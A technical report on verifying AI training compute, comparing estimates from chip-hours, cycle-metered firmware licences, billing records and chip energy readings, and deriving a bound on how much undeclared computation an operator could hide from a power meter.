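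Reflection's figures, published in November 2026, are also low. Beam's pretraining reached 21% utilisation when running steadily, but averaged 18% over all training steps because the job took time to regain speed after each restart. Half of the restarts needed more than 34 minutes to reach 90% of normal utilisation. In the next stage, which trained the model on longer texts, utilisation was 13.7% and then 7.7%. Part of that drop is probably an artefact, because Reflection's formula, like 6ND, omits the operations that compare tokens with one another. These operations were only about 2% of the total in pretraining, but their share grows with text length.

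Beam is a useful test of time-based estimates because Reflection also published the inputs for the 6ND formula. The model uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3×10^24 operations. On the hardware side, 3.2 million chip-hours at the 2,250 trillion operations per second that Reflection takes as the chip's bf16 peak give a ceiling of 2.6×10^25. The estimate then depends on which utilisation figure the verifier uses:

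| Utilisation | Estimated operations | Error as a share of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as in the example run | 1.05×10^25 | 68% |
| 21%, running steadily | 5.5×10^24 | 39% |
| 18%, average over all steps | 4.7×10^24 | 29% |
| 18%, applied only to the 77% of time that counted | 3.6×10^24 | 8% |

A verifier who assumed 40% utilisation would estimate that Beam's pretraining crossed the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, although it used a third of that number. Dividing the 6ND total by the ceiling shows that the chips performed 12.8% of the operations they could have performed over the 21.9 days. Reflection's table does not include this figure. To calculate it, a verifier would need to know the number of operations already, or get the average utilisation and the lost time from Reflection's logs.

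NVIDIA's internal clusters and Reflection's may not be typical of the developers with the largest runs, who have more to gain from tuning their software. Reflection shortened each pretraining step by 10% by replacing one small program that had been delaying communication between chips. If utilisation could be anywhere between 12.8% and 50%, a run of 10^26 operations on H100s could take between 56 and 220 million chip-hours. An operator who wanted a run to look small would aim for fewer chip-hours, which would also save money.

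Chip-hours are harder to convert into operations for reinforcement learning. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks, or about 7 million chip-hours, more than twice as many as in pretraining. For every chip updating the model, 3.9 to 5.4 others were generating answers for the model to learn from. These two kinds of work can have very different utilisation, and Reflection's utilisation table covers neither. From the chip-hours alone, a verifier could conclude only that the stage took fewer than about 5.7×10^25 bf16 operations.

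Published utilisation percentages also depend on the peak rate used to calculate them. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) describes training in a 4-bit format but divides the operations per second by the chip's bf16 peak, which is 2,500 trillion operations per second on NVIDIA's GB200. This is sensible for comparing training speeds, but a verifier who multiplied the resulting percentage by the fp4 peak would overestimate the operations fourfold. In the run on 6,144 GB200s that Pedersen and colleagues monitored, engineers sometimes switched from mixed formats to bf16 alone while debugging. The number of operations per second on each chip hardly changed, but utilisation rose because it was calculated against a lower peak rate.

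### The EU's hardware-based estimate

The European Commission lets developers use the same conversion from time in its guidelines for general-purpose models:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (in 6ND it is the number of parameters), L is the time in seconds, H is the peak rate and U is the average utilisation over that time. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. If there are several types of chip, H is the average of their peak rates, weighted by the number of chips of each type.

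The Commission works through two examples, assuming 50% utilisation in both. An image generator trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, each with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, comes to about 10^23 operations. A language model trained for 370,000 chip-hours on H100s comes to 6.5×10^23.

A developer who assumes 50% stays within the Commission's 30% margin if the true figure is between 35% and 65%. That covers the range NVIDIA's researchers consider healthy, but not the 20% average they found. For Beam's pretraining, using the average of 18% for the full 21.9 days would give an error of 29%, just within the margin, whereas using the steady figure of 21% would exceed it.

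These errors make the total too high, so they would lead a developer to report a model that is below the threshold. Underreporting is more worrying for a regulator, and a developer with a well-tuned cluster could underreport by using an outdated, low figure for U. The regulator can question the assumptions that the Commission expects developers to document, but the accuracy of C = N × L × H × U still depends on the developer's figure for U.

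How the developer measures U also matters. Reflection's percentages leave out recomputed activations, so a developer who took U from hardware counters would have to subtract the recomputation to get the same figure.

### Billing records as an upper limit

Heim and colleagues distinguish a customer's "theoretical" compute budget, which assumes a rate of work for the chips the customer has rented, from an "empirical" one based on readings from the hardware. Theoretical budgets need no new equipment. Cloud companies bill for on-demand machines in periods of a second to an hour, and for reserved machines by the day or month. Heim and colleagues consider these billing records very difficult or impossible for a customer to alter.

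Bills are most useful for showing that a customer has not reached a compute threshold. Even at its peak rate, an H100 would need 28 million chip-hours to perform 10^26 operations in bf16, or 14 million in fp8. A customer who has rented fewer hours than that across all providers cannot have reached the threshold with those chips. Very few customers rent more, so a regulator could concentrate on those who do.

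An estimate of the actual total is less certain. In a paper on how to do this kind of accounting, Heim and colleagues calculate that 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% utilisation. With the usual bf16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those chips would perform nearly 1.6×10^26 operations, and about 38,000 chips would be enough for 10^26. The gap is larger than the 30% the EU allows.

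A customer could also split a run among several cloud companies so that none of them would see the whole bill. Heim and colleagues therefore want providers to record the speed available to each customer as well as the total, because a very fast cluster can attract attention before the total reaches any limit. The same rules would have to cover developers' internal use, since some of the largest own their data centres and are not billed by a provider.

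Chip-hours work better when a rule limits how a company divides up its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies publish, perhaps every two weeks, what share of their chip-hours goes to improving capabilities, serving customers, safety work and so on. A third-party auditor would check the figures. Utilisation matters less here because the company reports shares of its hardware, not a number of operations. But chip-hours don't show what each chip was used for, so the company would also have to log and classify every job. It would separately estimate its idle hardware, including spares, chips that were down and new racks not yet in use. In one of the paper's example disclosures, idle chips make up 7% of the total.

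### A licence for a number of cycles

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, chose clock cycles for a licensing system that would make smuggled or stolen chips useless. The system needs only new firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, so manufacturers could add it to some chips they have already sold. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. It works as follows:

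1. A regulator creates a licence, a small file that contains the number of cycles allowed, the device ID of the one chip it is for, and a licence ID. The regulator signs the file with a private cryptographic key.
2. When the chip starts up, it looks for a licence in its permanent memory. The device ID must match its own, and the licence ID must be higher than any it has used before. The allowance must also be reasonable (not negative, for example), and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware.
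3. If no licence passes these checks, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
4. If a licence passes, the chip stores its ID so that nobody can use it again, and adds the allowance to a meter.
5. The meter counts down as cycles pass. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence.

Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which an H100 at 1.83 GHz would use up in 6.3 days. Each chip in the 117-day example run would need 19 such licences.

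A chip that is switched off loses whatever remains of its current licence. If the power failed halfway through the sample licence, the owner would lose about three days of use. Smaller licences would reduce the loss, but the chip would have to record more licence IDs, and it may have little secure memory for them. The licences have no expiry date, so an owner could save them up and keep computing after the regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more. Expiry dates would prevent stockpiling, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't set back.

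### Petrie's case for counting cycles

One of Petrie's four reasons for choosing cycles is that they are the closest proxy for the time a chip is in use, which is a simple basis for regulation. Cycles track time fairly loosely, since the sample licence would last 6.3 days at 1,830 MHz but 8.6 days at the 1,352 MHz average in NVIDIA's test. This is an advantage for limiting operations, because the slower chip does less work per day and the licence still covers the same maximum number of operations. But the simplicity of time is a reason to meter hours rather than cycles. Cloud companies bill in hours and legislators have set thresholds in operations, so a regulator would have to convert cycles into one or the other.

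The most convincing reason is that Petrie only wanted to switch chips on or off, without finer control over what they do. A stolen H100 in constant use would stop within about a week of its last licence, and the regulator could know this without estimating utilisation. The firmware also doesn't have to recognise different kinds of work, which Petrie thinks makes it simpler to build than the restrictions on cryptocurrency mining that NVIDIA added to some of its chips in 2021.

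The same property makes cycles a poor measure of training. A chip answering customers' questions uses up its licence as fast as one training a model at the same clock speed. So does a chip waiting for data, as long as its clock keeps running. If the licence counted operations instead, the waiting chip would use little of it. An inefficient operator therefore gets fewer operations from a cycle licence, and an operator who raises utilisation from 20% to 40% gets twice as much training from it.

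Petrie's next point, that all AI chips can count cycles, is hard to dispute. A meter based on cycles could work on chips from different manufacturers, even if their other counters had little in common. However, a cycle on one chip may involve far more arithmetic than a cycle on another.

The last reason, which Petrie offers cautiously, is that a chip probably has several clocks and could compare them to detect tampering. On an H100, the comparison would have to allow for legitimate differences, such as the 8% gap between the top speeds of the tensor cores and the rest of the chip.

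### Converting between chip generations

NVIDIA's GB200, a newer chip than the H100, has 148 blocks that each complete 8,192 bf16 operations per cycle, and its top clock speed is 2.062 GHz, according to Pedersen and colleagues. It therefore gets more done both in each cycle and in each second:

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| bf16 operations per cycle | 540,672 | 1,212,416 |
| Peak bf16 operations per second | 989 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
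| Chip-hours for 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation | 70 million | 28 million |
| Cycles for the same run | 4.6×10^20 | 2.1×10^20 |
| Duration of a 10^15-cycle licence at top speed | 6.3 days | 5.6 days |
| Most bf16 operations under that licence | 5.4×10^20 | 1.2×10^21 |
| Most operations in the chip's fastest format | 1.1×10^21 (fp8) | 4.8×10^21 (fp4) |

The change hardly matters for export control, since the licence would last nearly as long on either chip, but it does matter for a cap on training. If a regulator issued 185,000 of the sample licences for H100s, the chips could perform no more than 10^26 operations in bf16. The same number of licences for GB200s would allow 2.2×10^26 in bf16, and nearly 9×10^26 in fp4.

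Dean and Larsen would convert all chips into a common unit such as "H100-equivalents" and publish the conversion ratios. In any format that both chips support, an hour on a GB200 is worth about 2.5 hours on an H100. The ratio doubles if the GB200 trains in fp4 and the H100 in fp8. These ratios compare peak rates, and the real gain can be smaller. Pedersen and colleagues found that, for matrices with at least 4,096 rows, the GB200 was about 3.4 times as fast in fp4 as in bf16, compared with a theoretical factor of four.

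Peak rates don't always rise with each new chip. Reflection uses 2,250 trillion operations per second for its GB300s, 10% below the figure for the older GB200. A regulator would need a separate conversion from time to operations for each version of a chip, and would have to revise it when developers started training in a faster format on hardware they already owned.

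## Energy used by the chip

Chip-hours and cycles measure how long a chip was available for work. Energy tracks the work itself more closely, because every operation uses some electricity and an idle chip draws much less power than a busy one. A power sensor measures watts (joules per second), and an energy meter adds up the power over time. A chip that draws a steady 700 watts for an hour uses about 2.5 million joules, or 0.7 kilowatt-hours.

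To convert joules into operations, a verifier has to know which equipment the meter covers and how much energy each operation takes. The equipment is fairly easy to establish, but the energy per operation varied 25-fold on a single chip in the most detailed experiment so far.

### From the chip to the building

On most NVIDIA accelerators, the power sensor sits on the circuit board beside the chip. The supply current flows through a resistor with very low resistance, and the voltage across it is proportional to the current. Multiplying the current by the supply voltage gives the power drawn by the whole board, including the memory.

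Even chip-level readings differ in which components they cover. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested NVIDIA's GH200, which combines a GPU with a CPU. One reading meant to cover only the GPU also rose when only the CPU was busy. AMD's MI300A gives one figure for its CPU, GPU and memory combined.

A sensor slightly further from the chip also measures energy lost in voltage conversion. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) compared two sets of sensors on the American supercomputer Frontier. The sensors inside the accelerator package read about 9% lower than those on the server's motherboard, which measure the electricity before its final voltage reduction. On another system, two of the four accelerators in each server shared a power line with network cards, so the researchers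 subtracted 30 watts from those accelerators' readings.

A meter on the whole server also counts the energy used by fans, storage drives and the baseboard, and the energy lost in the power supplies, according to *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026). *Sustainable AI Training via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2025) describes metered power strips, which can measure a rack or a cluster. A meter on the building's supply also counts cooling and backup power. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the building's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses.

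*From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) gives an example of a site whose computing equipment draws 54.5 kW and needs about 68 kW at the mains, a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.25. A figure of 180 kW for the same site would have implied a PUE of 3.3, so the researchers concluded that it was probably the capacity of the electrical supply, with room for expansion. A verifier who mistook this capacity for consumption would have overestimated the site's power use by a factor of 2.6.

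PUE also does not measure how well the chips are used. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (He, 2025) points out that PUE cannot be converted into operations per watt.

Buildings already have electricity meters, and Ansari considers their readings a usable but coarse proxy for compute. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kWh a day, while the 25,000 H100s in the example run would use 420,000 kWh a day at 700 watts each. But climate simulations and other scientific computing also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would misclassify such work as AI training.

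### How accurate the sensors are

Yang and colleagues tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs by switching them between high and low loads. Where they had physical access to a card, they also placed an external meter between it and its power supply. The A100 updated its power reading every 100 milliseconds but measured power during only 25 of them, so it missed the other 75. The H100's "instant" reading had the same gaps, but its default reading averaged power over one second.

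The sensors also had an error of roughly ±5%, or about 35 watts on a chip drawing 700 watts. NVIDIA's documentation gave the error as only 5 watts.

The gaps matter most for short programs. When Yang and colleagues ran nine programs once each and used the readings uncorrected, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average. Repeating each program for at least five seconds, adding short delays and discarding the start-up period reduced the error to about 5%, which came from the sensors. A 117-day training run would yield about 100 million readings per chip, so the gaps should largely average out unless the training steps are synchronized with the sensor's readings. The 5% error would remain on each chip. It might average out over thousands of chips, but Yang and colleagues warn that this isn't guaranteed.

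NVIDIA's data-centre chips now also keep a running total of energy in thousandths of a joule. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses the difference between two readings of this counter, because power readings averaged over a second blur short events. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) calls the counter "exact for the purpose", but notes that most workstation and consumer cards lack it. "Exact" may be too strong, since Kimpson and colleagues found no published accuracy figure for the counter on the A100, and NVIDIA does not document whether it has the same gaps as the power sensor.

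Tests of newer sensors are encouraging but incomplete. During product development, the motherboard meters in the AMD systems were accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on the newer machine. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) compared readings from two NVIDIA cards with those from an external server meter and found an almost perfectly linear relationship, but a sensor that always read 5% too low would also produce a straight line. External meters have errors too, up to 3.5% for the wall-socket meter in *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026).

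Some new chips don't report the energy they use. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) found many performance counters on NVIDIA's GB10, a chip for small AI computers, but no energy reading for its processor, its memory or the chip as a whole.

### Why energy per operation varies

The power of a digital chip follows a standard formula:

P = αCV²f + P_static

Here C is capacitance, not training compute: the electric charge the chip's circuits hold per volt. V is the supply voltage, f is the number of clock cycles per second, and α is the share of the capacitance that switches in an average cycle. Static power is the power that doesn't depend on switching, such as power lost to current that leaks through transistors when they are off.

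If the chip completes n operations per cycle on average, it performs n × f operations per second. Dividing power by this rate gives the energy per operation:

energy per operation = αCV² ÷ n + P_static ÷ (n × f)

The clock frequency cancels out of the switching term because a faster clock increases switching and the number of operations in the same proportion, but it stays in the static term. A chip that is slow, or spends much of its time waiting for data, spreads its static power over fewer operations per second, so its measured energy per operation is higher.

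Kimpson and colleagues measured between 62.9 and 96.2 watts on an idle A100, depending on what it had just been doing. When the chip multiplied zeros in fp16, each additional operation used 0.77 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule). Dividing total energy by total operations gave a figure 0.39 pJ higher, because it included a share of the energy the chip would have used anyway.

Four factors determine the switching energy:

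- **Number format.** Arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits needs smaller circuits, so each operation switches less capacitance.
- **Operand values.** A wire that carries the same bit twice in a row doesn't switch. Multiplying zeros therefore takes less energy than multiplying random numbers, even though the number of operations is the same.
- **Data locality.** Fetching numbers from distant memory switches more circuits than reusing numbers already on the chip.
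- **Voltage.** Energy rises with the square of the voltage, so going from 0.9 to 1.1 volts adds about 50%. Chips usually need a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, so frequency still has an indirect effect.

A power meter shows only the combined result. The same number of joules could come from a few expensive operations or many cheap ones.

### Measurements on the A100

Kimpson and colleagues measured three of these factors in a preprint from November 2026. They repeatedly multiplied two square matrices with 2,048 rows, which takes about 17 billion operations each time. They tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of operand values and two memory arrangements, using four measurements of about 1.5 seconds for each. In one memory arrangement, the program reused the same pair of matrices, which mostly stayed in the chip's cache. In the other, it rotated through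 eight pairs, so the chip had to keep fetching them from main memory.

| Factor | Change in energy per operation |
|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5-fold |
| Operand values | 1.88-fold |
| Data locality | 1.04-fold |
| Voltage | about 1.5-fold (assumed, not measured) |

Energy per operation was lowest for int8 with zeros, at 0.786 pJ, and highest for fp32 with a pattern in which every bit flipped from one number to the next, at 19.5 pJ. Within fp16, it ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 pJ.

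The 25-fold range between the extremes is too pessimistic for honest accounting. The fp32 calculations ran on the chip's ordinary arithmetic units, but large training runs do most of their calculations on the tensor cores in 16 bits or fewer. The lower end of the fp16 range is also unrealistic because it comes from multiplying zeros. In a separate fp16 test, multiplying random numbers chosen to resemble the values in a real model took about as much energy as the worst-case pattern. An ordinary fp16 job dominated by matrix multiplication should therefore be closer to 2 pJ than to 1 pJ on this chip.

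Earlier experiments also found that operand values affect power. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) found that changing only the numbers in a 64-bit matrix multiplication could raise an A100's power by 67%. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), the multiplication was also about 4% slower with random numbers than with fixed ones, so the energy per operation rose by about 74%. The same paper describes a 2024 study by Gregersen and others that found power changes of nearly 40% on an A100 and repeated some of the tests on an H100.

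The effect of locality is probably tiny only for large matrix multiplications, which reuse each number many times. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that an H100 uses 0.52 pJ for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 pJ to move one bit to or from memory. Fetching a 16-bit number would then take 187 pJ, as much energy as 360 operations. A job that used each number only a few times would spend most of its energy moving data.

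Kimpson and colleagues' main results come from one A100. Three more chips of the same model agreed to within 2–3%, but other chip models could differ much more. Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock speed, which stayed between 1,335 and 1,410 MHz, so they could not test the effect of voltage. They also relied on the chip's own energy counter.

The matrix test's most serious limitation may be that it uses only one kind of calculation. When the same team ran part of a trained language model on real text, mostly to see how much energy useful work takes, each additional operation took 2.54 or 3.21 pJ, depending on the configuration. The model's weights were in int8, for which the matrix test suggests no more than about 1.5 pJ. Some of the difference comes from the attention calculations, which compare tokens with one another and ran in fp16. Even so, a verifier who took the energy per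 operation from a matrix test would have overestimated the number of operations in this model.

### The example run in joules

The H100's rated power is 700 watts. If every chip in the example run drew that much throughout:

- 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds × 700 watts ≈ 1.8×10^14 joules, or 49 GWh
- 1.8×10^14 joules ÷ 10^26 operations ≈ 1.8 pJ per operation

Multiplying the 49 GWh by a PUE of 1.25 gives 61 GWh at the building's meter. The actual reading would be higher, because the 49 GWh leaves out the network and the rest of each server.

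Real chips often draw less than their rated power. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, measured NVIDIA's newer B200, rated at 1,000 watts. It drew 93% of that while training a large vision transformer, but only 58% while training ResNet-50, an older type of image model. At those percentages of its rated power, the example run would use 46 or 29 GWh. The researchers read the built-in sensor on one chip in eight and assumed the rest drew about the same.

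The total also depends on the number format and the chip. The table below assumes 40% utilisation and full rated power for the H100 and B200, and uses the measured energy per operation for the A100. The B200's peak rates, 2,250 trillion operations per second in bf16 and 4,500 trillion in fp8, come from *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026).

| Chip and format | Energy per operation | Energy for 10^26 operations |
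|---|---|---|
| H100, bf16 | 1.8 pJ | 49 GWh |
| H100, fp8 | 0.9 pJ | 25 GWh |
| B200, bf16 | 1.1 pJ | 31 GWh |
| B200, fp8 | 0.6 pJ | 15 GWh |
| A100, fp16 matrix test | 1.10–2.19 pJ | 31–61 GWh |
| A100, most expensive fp32 setting | 19.5 pJ | 540 GWh |

A verifier who applied the H100's bf16 energy per operation to a B200 run of 10^26 operations would estimate 6.3×10^25. If the B200 run used fp8, the estimate would fall to 3.1×10^25. A limit in joules would therefore become looser with each more efficient chip, unless regulators kept lowering it.

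The fp8 rows probably overstate the saving, because halving the number of bits doesn't halve the energy of everything a chip does. McDaniel and colleagues found that mixed precision, which does part of a calculation in a shorter format, reduced the servers' energy use by 79% on a benchmark dominated by arithmetic, but by only 31% on one limited by memory.

Newer chips aren't always more efficient. Zand and colleagues found that the B300, the B200's successor, processed 11% more images per joule than the B200 with a large vision transformer. With ConvNeXt, another image model, it used three times as much energy per image as the B200 and drew only 36% of its rated power. The chip was apparently idle between many small programs, which the researchers suspected was due to either launch overhead or immature software. A software update could therefore change how many operations a joule represents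 on the same hardware.

Setting a single variable in NVIDIA's software can reduce the energy used for an fp32 matrix multiplication while raising the number of operations the hardware performs about ninefold. The software replaces the multiplication with nine in bf16 and combines the results. *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) reports that this delivered about 40% more fp32 arithmetic per joule for larger matrices on a GB200.

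### Converting joules for an honest developer

A cooperative developer can avoid most of these problems by calibrating the meter on the actual job. Enskat and Wiesner's experiments show how much this could help. In nearly 3,000 tests across six GPU models, they ran a full training step on a single chip and compared its power with its utilisation. A straight line fitted for each chip predicted its power with an average error of about 10%. Fitting a separate line for each number format and batch size (the number of text samples processed together) reduced the error to about 1%.

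A verifier has to infer utilisation from power, which magnifies any error in the power figure. On the A100, each percentage point of utilisation added about 4.5 watts to a chip that drew roughly 300. A 10% error in power, or 30 watts, therefore corresponds to nearly seven percentage points of utilisation. The A100 averaged 28% utilisation with the largest batches, so the estimated number of operations would be off by about a quarter. A 1% error in power would put the estimate off by only 2–3%.

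One conversion factor isn't enough, because the energy used per operation varies with batch size. With a batch size of 1, the A100's utilisation dropped from 28% to 0.4%, but its power fell only from 307 to 189 watts, so each operation took about forty times as much energy. Developers of large models avoid such small batches because they waste expensive chips. Enskat and Wiesner also left out the faster attention programs that developers normally use, as well as communication between chips, so their error figures may not apply to a large cluster.

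To calibrate the meter, a developer could run a short sample of the real training job, calculate its operations from the matrix sizes and divide the measured joules by that number. This energy per operation would apply to the rest of the run until the model, format, batch size or chip changed. Yang and colleagues found that each sensor's error was a nearly constant percentage, so most of the 5% error would cancel out if the same sensors measured both the sample and the full run. The final estimate should fall well within the 30% margin that the European Commission allows.

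A developer who can do this calibration can also calculate the total from 6ND, so the energy measurement is mainly useful for checking that calculation. Suppose a software error tripled the reported total of the example run to 3×10^26 bf16 operations. The 49 GWh would then work out to 0.6 pJ per operation. An H100 at its full rated power would use 0.71 pJ per operation even at its peak rate, so an auditor would have good reason to question the report.

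Underreporting is harder to detect. If the developer reported only a third of the operations, the same energy would imply 5.3 pJ per operation, or about 13% utilisation at full power. Reflection's Beam model averaged 12.8% over its pretraining period, so the auditor might reasonably conclude that the run was just inefficient.

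## How much undeclared computation a power reading can rule out

An operator declares a job, and a meter records the energy the chips used. An auditor who suspects deception needs to know the most computation the chips could have done with that energy beyond the declared job. A best estimate of what ran does not give that maximum.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of check compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computation a data centre did and how much of it the declared jobs account for. If the remainder is too small for a large training run, the data centre can't have hidden one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes this last step as difficult for most ways of classifying what chips do.

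Undeclared computation is difficult to rule out from power readings because the same energy use is consistent with several amounts of computation. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might only be able to draw up a "menu of options" for each chip, such as one number of operations if it was training and another if it was serving customers. A dishonest operator would claim whichever option suited it. Kimpson and colleagues derived a limit, β, on how much an operator can gain this way. It is the largest amount of undeclared computation that an energy reading can't exclude.

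### Two assumptions

Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust the meter, which sits outside the chip and which the operator can't falsify. Random measurement errors average out over a long period, so the derivation treats the energy total as exact. The operator controls everything else, including the number formats, the values in the matrices, the clock speed and the state of the chip when idle.

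They also assume that the declared work ran. A power meter can't confirm this, so the verifier would need a separate protocol to check it. If an operator declared 10^26 operations but performed only half of them, it could use the energy for the other half on something else, and β would not include it.

The declaration has to count hardware operations, including repeated ones, because those use energy too. A false claim of recomputed activations could therefore hide extra training, as it could with a direct count of operations. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could cap the ratio of hardware operations to model operations. The strictest cap would ban recomputation, which would make training considerably less efficient.

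### The energy limit

Undeclared work can only add energy, so the verifier has grounds for suspicion only if the total is too high. For a declared job of D operations, the verifier has to accept any total up to the most that an honest run could have used:

highest honest total = e_high × D + I_high

Here e_high is the most energy one declared operation could use, and I_high is the most energy the chip could use over the same period for everything other than computing. A lower cut-off would catch more undeclared work but would also put some honest operators under suspicion.

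A dishonest operator does the declared job as cheaply as possible, at e_low per operation, and keeps the idle energy down to I_low. That leaves some energy to spare below the cut-off:

spare energy = (e_high − e_low) × D + (I_high − I_low)

The operator spends it on the cheapest operations the chip can perform, at e_u each:

undeclared operations ≤ spare energy ÷ e_u

The value of e_u is the energy that an extra operation adds, excluding any share of idle power. A verifier who used the average energy per operation instead would underestimate how much the operator could hide.

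To make the result independent of the length of the period, Kimpson and colleagues divide it by the chip's capacity, the number of operations it could perform in that time at its peak rate in the declared format. D divided by this capacity is the declared utilisation, h. The energy limit then becomes a straight line:

energy limit = s·h + b

- s = (e_high − e_low) ÷ e_u
- b = (I_high − I_low) ÷ (e_u × capacity)

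The slope s is the uncertainty about a declared operation's energy relative to the energy of an undeclared one. Every declared operation adds to the total uncertainty, so a busier chip can hide more undeclared computation. The constant b comes from the uncertainty about idle power and applies even if the operator declares no work.

### The capacity limit

Undeclared operations also need time on the chip. Even at the peak rate, the declared job takes up a share h of the period, which leaves 1 − h for anything else. The chip may get through more operations in that time if it uses a faster number format:

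capacity limit = (1 − h)γ

Here γ is the peak rate in the undeclared format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. The A100's int8 peak is twice its fp16 peak of 312 trillion operations per second, so γ is 2 if the operator declares fp16 work and hides int8 work. The verifier doesn't need a power meter for this limit, because it is the ceiling from chip-hours after subtracting the time the declared job needs.

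β is the smaller of the two limits. The energy limit rises with h while the capacity limit falls, and the operator chooses h by deciding what to declare. The verifier can therefore rely only on the highest value of β, written β*, which occurs where the limits are equal:

- s·h + b = (1 − h)γ
- h = (γ − b) ÷ (s + γ)
- β* = γ(s + b) ÷ (s + γ)

Putting this value of h into the capacity limit gives the last line. The formula holds as long as b is smaller than γ. If s is very large, β* approaches γ, and the meter rules out almost nothing beyond what the chip's capacity already rules out.

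### The bound for an A100

Kimpson and colleagues quantified the bound using their measurements of an A100. The declared work is in fp16, at 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation, and the undeclared work is in int8, at no less than 0.51 pJ per operation. Idle readings ran from 62.9 to 96.2 watts, and allowing for 5% meter error at each end widens the spread to 41.2 watts.

- s = (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 ≈ 2.14
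- b = 41.2 watts ÷ (0.51 pJ × 312×10^12 operations per second) ≈ 0.26
- β* = 2 × (2.14 + 0.26) ÷ (2.14 + 2) ≈ 1.16, at h ≈ 0.42

The power reading therefore can't rule out undeclared work equal to 1.16 times the most the chip could have done in fp16. The figure can exceed 1 because int8 operations run twice as fast as fp16 operations.

Calculating in watts gives the same result. At 42% utilisation, the chip performs 131 trillion declared operations per second. An uncertainty of 1.09 pJ per operation amounts to 143 watts, and the idle range brings the total to 184 watts. At 0.51 pJ per operation, 184 watts could power about 361 trillion undeclared operations per second, or 1.16 times the fp16 peak rate. The declared work leaves the chip free 58% of the time, which is just long enough to perform the undeclared operations in int8.

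The table shows how the two limits change with the declared utilisation:

| Declared utilisation | Energy limit | Capacity limit | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 1.11 | 1.20 | 1.11 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Above 42% utilisation, the power reading does not tighten the bound, and at 40% it does so only slightly. If the example run of 10^26 operations used A100s at 40% utilisation, and the bound applied equally to every chip, chip-hours alone would limit undeclared computation to 3.0×10^26 operations. The power reading would lower that limit to 2.8×10^26, still nearly three times the declared run.

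The meter is much more useful for chips that are supposed to be idle, where it lowers the limit on undeclared computation from 2.00 to 0.26. An agreement to switch chips off or leave them unused would therefore be easier to verify by power than a cap on a working cluster.

These figures assume that the verifier has confirmed the declared number format. Otherwise the energy used by the declared work could fall anywhere within the 25-fold range from int8 to fp32, and s would be far larger.

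The number format of the undeclared work also matters. Kimpson and colleagues don't consider int8 viable for pretraining, so they argue that an operator secretly training a frontier model would probably use fp16 or bf16. If the undeclared work is restricted to fp16, γ falls to 1, the lowest energy per operation rises to 0.76 pJ, and β* falls to 0.66.

That restriction is reasonable for pretraining on an A100, but less so for other work and newer chips. Reinforcement learning involves generating large amounts of text, which a model can do in int8, and developers already train in fp8 and fp4 on newer hardware. Even the A100 supports int4, which is faster than int8. NVIDIA's *A100 datasheet* lists it at 1,248 trillion operations per second, which would make γ equal to 4. Kimpson and colleagues didn't measure int4, but β* would be 1.56 if int4 used as much energy per operation as int8, and higher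 if it used less.

### What other checks would add

The verifier can lower the bound by learning more about the declared work or by making assumptions about the undeclared work. Kimpson and colleagues add three such restrictions in turn. The last column below applies each value of β at 40% utilisation to the example run on A100s.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | β* | Undeclared operations possible alongside the example run |
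|---|---|---|
| Energy total and declared format | 1.16 | 2.8×10^26 |
| Also re-runs the declared work, at a known clock speed | 0.34 | 7.5×10^25 |
| Also assumes that undeclared work resembles the measured transformer blocks | 0.071 | 1.5×10^25 |
| Also assumes that the chip was never cold | 0.059 | 1.2×10^25 |

The verifier can re-run the declared job with the same data on its own hardware and measure the energy. This replaces the range of 1.10 to 2.19 pJ with a single figure, apart from any difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. Kimpson and colleagues assume a difference of 0.05 pJ. The A100s they compared differed by 0.02 to 0.04 pJ, which would give a β* of 0.29 to 0.32. They have no measurements for other chip models or cooling systems, where the difference is probably larger. At 0.2 pJ, β* would be about 0.54.

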